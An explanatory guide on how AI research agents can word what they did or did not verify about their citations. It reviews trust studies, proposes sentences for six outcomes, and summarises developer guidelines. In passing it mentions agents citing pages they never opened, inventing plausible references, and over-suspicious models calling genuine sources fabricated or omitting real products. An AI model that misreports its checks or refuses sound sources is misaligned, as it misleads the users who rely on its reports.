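Participants in experiments look at sources more often, but still infrequently. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked GPT-4 their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bare number, and its address appeared when the participant hovered over it. Participants hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%).

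In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, but the students rarely used the references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

People describe themselves as more careful than their low click rates suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots at least monthly. Only 39 said that they never verify answers, and 14 said that they always do. This is consistent with the low click rates, since someone who checks one answer in fifty can also say that they sometimes verify answers. But an answer has to work for a reader who won't open any of its sources.

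### What citations do to trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 American adults saw answers to nine questions on public affairs, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invented, broken or otherwise invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. Links had a stronger effect on participants with less education.

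Ding and colleagues found the same effect with citations picked at random from other people's questions. One citation raised trust about as much as five. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, and among the answers that participants had checked, those with random citations scored no better than those with no citation (7.55 and 7.73 out of 10). Participants checked few answers, though, and may have chosen ones they already doubted. Still, a bare citation number looks the same whether the source is relevant or random, so readers can tell which it is only by opening the source.

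Checking sources seems to help users. Warren and colleagues report that participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. According to the literature review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they give weak support.

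A bad citation is worse than none because it makes an unsupported claim more believable to the large majority of readers who don't check it. An agent gains nothing by adding four weak references to one good one.

### Confidence labels

An alternative is to show how confident the model is. Li and Aral tested this by highlighting low-confidence text in orange and high-confidence text in green. Highlighting reduced trust whether participants saw only orange or both colours. Participants also clicked less and spent less time on the results, so highlighting didn't prompt them to check.

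In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a wrong answer, and the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one. Most participants also saw an indicator of confidence, an indicator of sources, or both.

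Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect answers 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither had much effect. Even answers marked low confidence averaged well above the middle of the scale. The effects might be larger in real use, because the participants had no decision to make.

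Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason these labels work poorly. Some read "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

More detailed labels can be counterproductive. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect errors. A more structured display reduced link clicks and web searches, possibly because participants relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of checking for themselves.

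Confidence is also a poor thing to report because models can stay confident after a false top search result has misled them. A verification status avoids this problem by reporting something that happened, such as whether the agent opened the page. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the closest equivalent was a set of source icons with a sentence such as "not all the sources I checked agree on this information". Participants in that group gave the highest ratings for how well the chatbot helped them evaluate the answer (3.50, compared with 3.34 for a confidence label in a chat bubble). The difference is small, and none of these studies tested sentences that report which checks an agent made, so the wording proposed here is an inference from their results.

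### Wording for six outcomes

The four statuses in the agent's record are enough for a program, but a reader also needs the reason for each status, because a paywall and a missing page call for different next steps. The table lists six outcomes that cover most cases. Its names and figures are invented, and several come from the earlier example about road salt.

| Outcome | Poor sentence | Good sentence |
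|---|---|---|
| Opened, and supports the claim | "Verified: salt levels in the River Wend have risen by 12%." | "Salt levels in the River Wend rose by 12% from 2015 to 2024, according to the county's monitoring report." |
| Opened, but publisher not established | "The Rivers Agency reports that salt kills one in five young trout." | "A page under the Rivers Agency's name puts trout deaths at one in five, but I couldn't confirm that the agency runs the site." |
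| Found only in a search result | "A 2023 study found that salt halves mayfly numbers." | "The search extract from a 2023 study mentions a 50% fall in mayflies. I haven't read the study itself." |
| Address dead, but archived | "The council spread 4,100 tonnes of salt (link unavailable)." | "The council spread 4,100 tonnes of salt last year, according to its winter report. The report is no longer on the council's site, so this link goes to a copy archived in March." |
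| Could not be opened | "The 31% figure is unverified and may be fabricated." | "Salt reduced hatching, according to the article's abstract. The journal's site refused my request, so I couldn't check the 31% figure." |
| No trace found | "The Lakes Institute report is fake." | "I found no report with this title on the institute's site, in the web archive or through a general search." |

In the record, the first and fourth outcomes count as "supported". If the agent couldn't establish a page's publisher, the page is "unchecked". If the agent found a source only in a search result or couldn't open it, the source is "exists, text unchecked" when a registry or an official site confirms the document, and "unchecked" otherwise. If the agent finds no trace of a reference that the model produced from memory, it should reject the reference. If the reference came from the user or a published bibliography,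 the agent should mark it "unchecked", since those references are more often real.

The good sentence for the first outcome has no label because that outcome should be the ordinary case, and a "verified" badge on every sentence would make warnings harder to notice. Readers may also take "verified" to mean that the claim is true, when the agent has established only that a genuine document supports it.

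### Why the wording takes this form

**The warning should appear beside the claim.** All nine systems that Ouyang and Narechania examined in July 2025 cited sources within the text, and seven showed a preview when the user moved the mouse over a citation. Most readers would miss a warning inside the preview or a note at the end of a long report. The warning should also cover only the part of the claim that is in doubt. In the hatching example, the abstract supports the reduction, and only the 31% is in doubt.

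The agent tells the user what it did or didn't check, as in "I haven't read the study itself." That sentence has one meaning, whereas eight people understood "low confidence" in several ways. If the agent did read the source, the most useful addition is a short quotation. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred designs with excerpts, and one liked seeing exactly which part came from the source. The procedure already saves the supporting passage, so showing it takes almost no extra work.

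**"I couldn't open it" and "it doesn't exist" need different evidence.** A refused request is almost no evidence that the document doesn't exist. To say that, the agent needs a complete list that should include the document, such as the table of contents of the cited journal issue. Without such a list, the agent should say where it looked. The user may know of a better place to look, such as a library that holds the printed report.

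A source can exist and still be unreliable. Even a retracted article has a DOI record, and a content farm's article can support the claim word for word. In such cases, the agent should add a sentence about the source, such as "The only page I found for this is on a site that names no authors or editors." When several pages share one origin, the agent should name it, as in "according to the council's own press release".

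The program should accept a sentence without a citation, because a reader can see that the claim has no link and treat it with caution. An invented reference removes that signal and, according to Li and Aral's results, adds as much trust as a real one. Requiring a citation for every sentence can lead the model to invent plausible ones.

### Too much warning, and too little

Suppose a report has 20 citations and two are bad. A notice at the top that "some sources may be inaccurate" is true but gives the reader no idea where to look. A reader who checks two citations at random will find 0.2 bad ones on average. If the agent instead attaches specific warnings to three citations, including both bad ones, a reader who checks those three will find both.

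General hedging has a similar weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged answers made users less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. People probably also stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day. Warren and colleagues' experiment couldn't test this, because each participant saw only one answer.

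One sentence can cover many citations with the same problem if it identifies them. For example, an agent might write that it read only the abstracts of the four articles it cites from a publisher because the publisher's site refused every request.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and accuse a genuine source. Most references that automatic checkers flag in published papers turn out to be real, so an agent that calls each one "fabricated" will usually be wrong. A student who trusts it might tell a supervisor that a reference in the supervisor's own paper is invented, when it is a 1970s book with no DOI. It would be better for the agent to say "I didn't find this in Crossref or Google Books, but both miss older books", so the student knows to check elsewhere.

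An agent that leaves out every source it couldn't confirm will tilt its answer towards whatever is easiest to fetch, because many good newspapers and journals block automated visitors while content farms allow them. An over-suspicious model can also leave out legitimate products it doesn't recognise, as one did with a real software tool. It is often better to cite a well-documented article that the agent couldn't open, and say so, than to rely on an open page of unknown quality.

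### When to leave a source out

The choice depends mainly on whether the agent has evidence against the source or lacks evidence for it, and on how serious a mistake would be.

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Another source, which the agent has read, supports the same claim | Cite that one and drop the weaker one |
| The source is invented, comes from an impostor or doesn't support the claim | Leave it out, unless the user supplied it or asked about it |
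| The document exists but the agent couldn't read it, and a mistake would cost little | Include it with a warning |
| The document exists but the agent couldn't read it, and a mistake could do harm | Name the document and leave out the unconfirmed detail |
| Only rejected or untraceable sources make the claim | Drop the claim, or say that nothing adequate turned up if the user asked about it |

The fourth row is stricter than the third because warnings seem to be weak protection. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. Yet the confidence indicators in the experiment appeared to have less effect on medical answers than on the others. Leaving out an unconfirmed drug dose is safer than printing it with a caveat. The agent could write, "The manufacturer's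 leaflet gives the starting dose, but I couldn't open it. A pharmacist can confirm the dose."

One exception is a rejected source that the user is likely to come across. If a lookalike of the Rivers Agency's site ranks first in a search, a short warning about its address is worth including even though the agent didn't use the page.

When an agent finds no adequate source, it should write "I found no reliable source for the claim that salt levels in northern lakes have doubled" rather than "There is no evidence that salt levels in northern lakes have doubled," which is a claim about the whole literature. It should also say where it looked. It can then offer the nearest claim it can support, such as the figure for a single river.

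### What developers' guidelines ask for

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. Under the October 27, 2025 version, the model should describe significant viewpoints, particularly those that reliable sources support, and provide citations "when appropriate". It should also be forthright about its knowledge, confidence and actions, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". A user or developer can override this default only with an explicit instruction.

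The Model Spec's test applies directly to the third outcome in the table of wordings. Agents often cite pages they never opened, which would probably surprise many readers. By that test, the agent should disclose when it relied on a search extract. A long extract is sometimes as good as a visit, as OpenAI could point out, but readers can't tell how long the extract was.

According to the same passage, when an account of possible side effects would be long, the model should summarise the key points and offer a fuller audit trail on request. For citations, this would mean a short note beside the claim on how far the source was checked, with the complete verification record available to anyone who asks.

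OpenAI has since reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant with an update on March 3, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The August 18, 2026 revision of its Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user cites a document that nobody can find, the citation is arguably such a premise.

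Models may fall short of these aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can also conflict, and that a framework called the chain of command decides which ones apply. A developer may ask for short answers without remarks on sources, so a user who wants to know what was checked may have to ask.

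Anthropic's documentation for its search and fetch tools covers the data they return more than how an agent should word its report to the user. An application can show readers the excerpt and retrieval time that the tools return. The fetch tool gives all HTTP errors the same label, so an agent that relies on it alone can report that it couldn't open a page, but needs a separate request to the site to say why.
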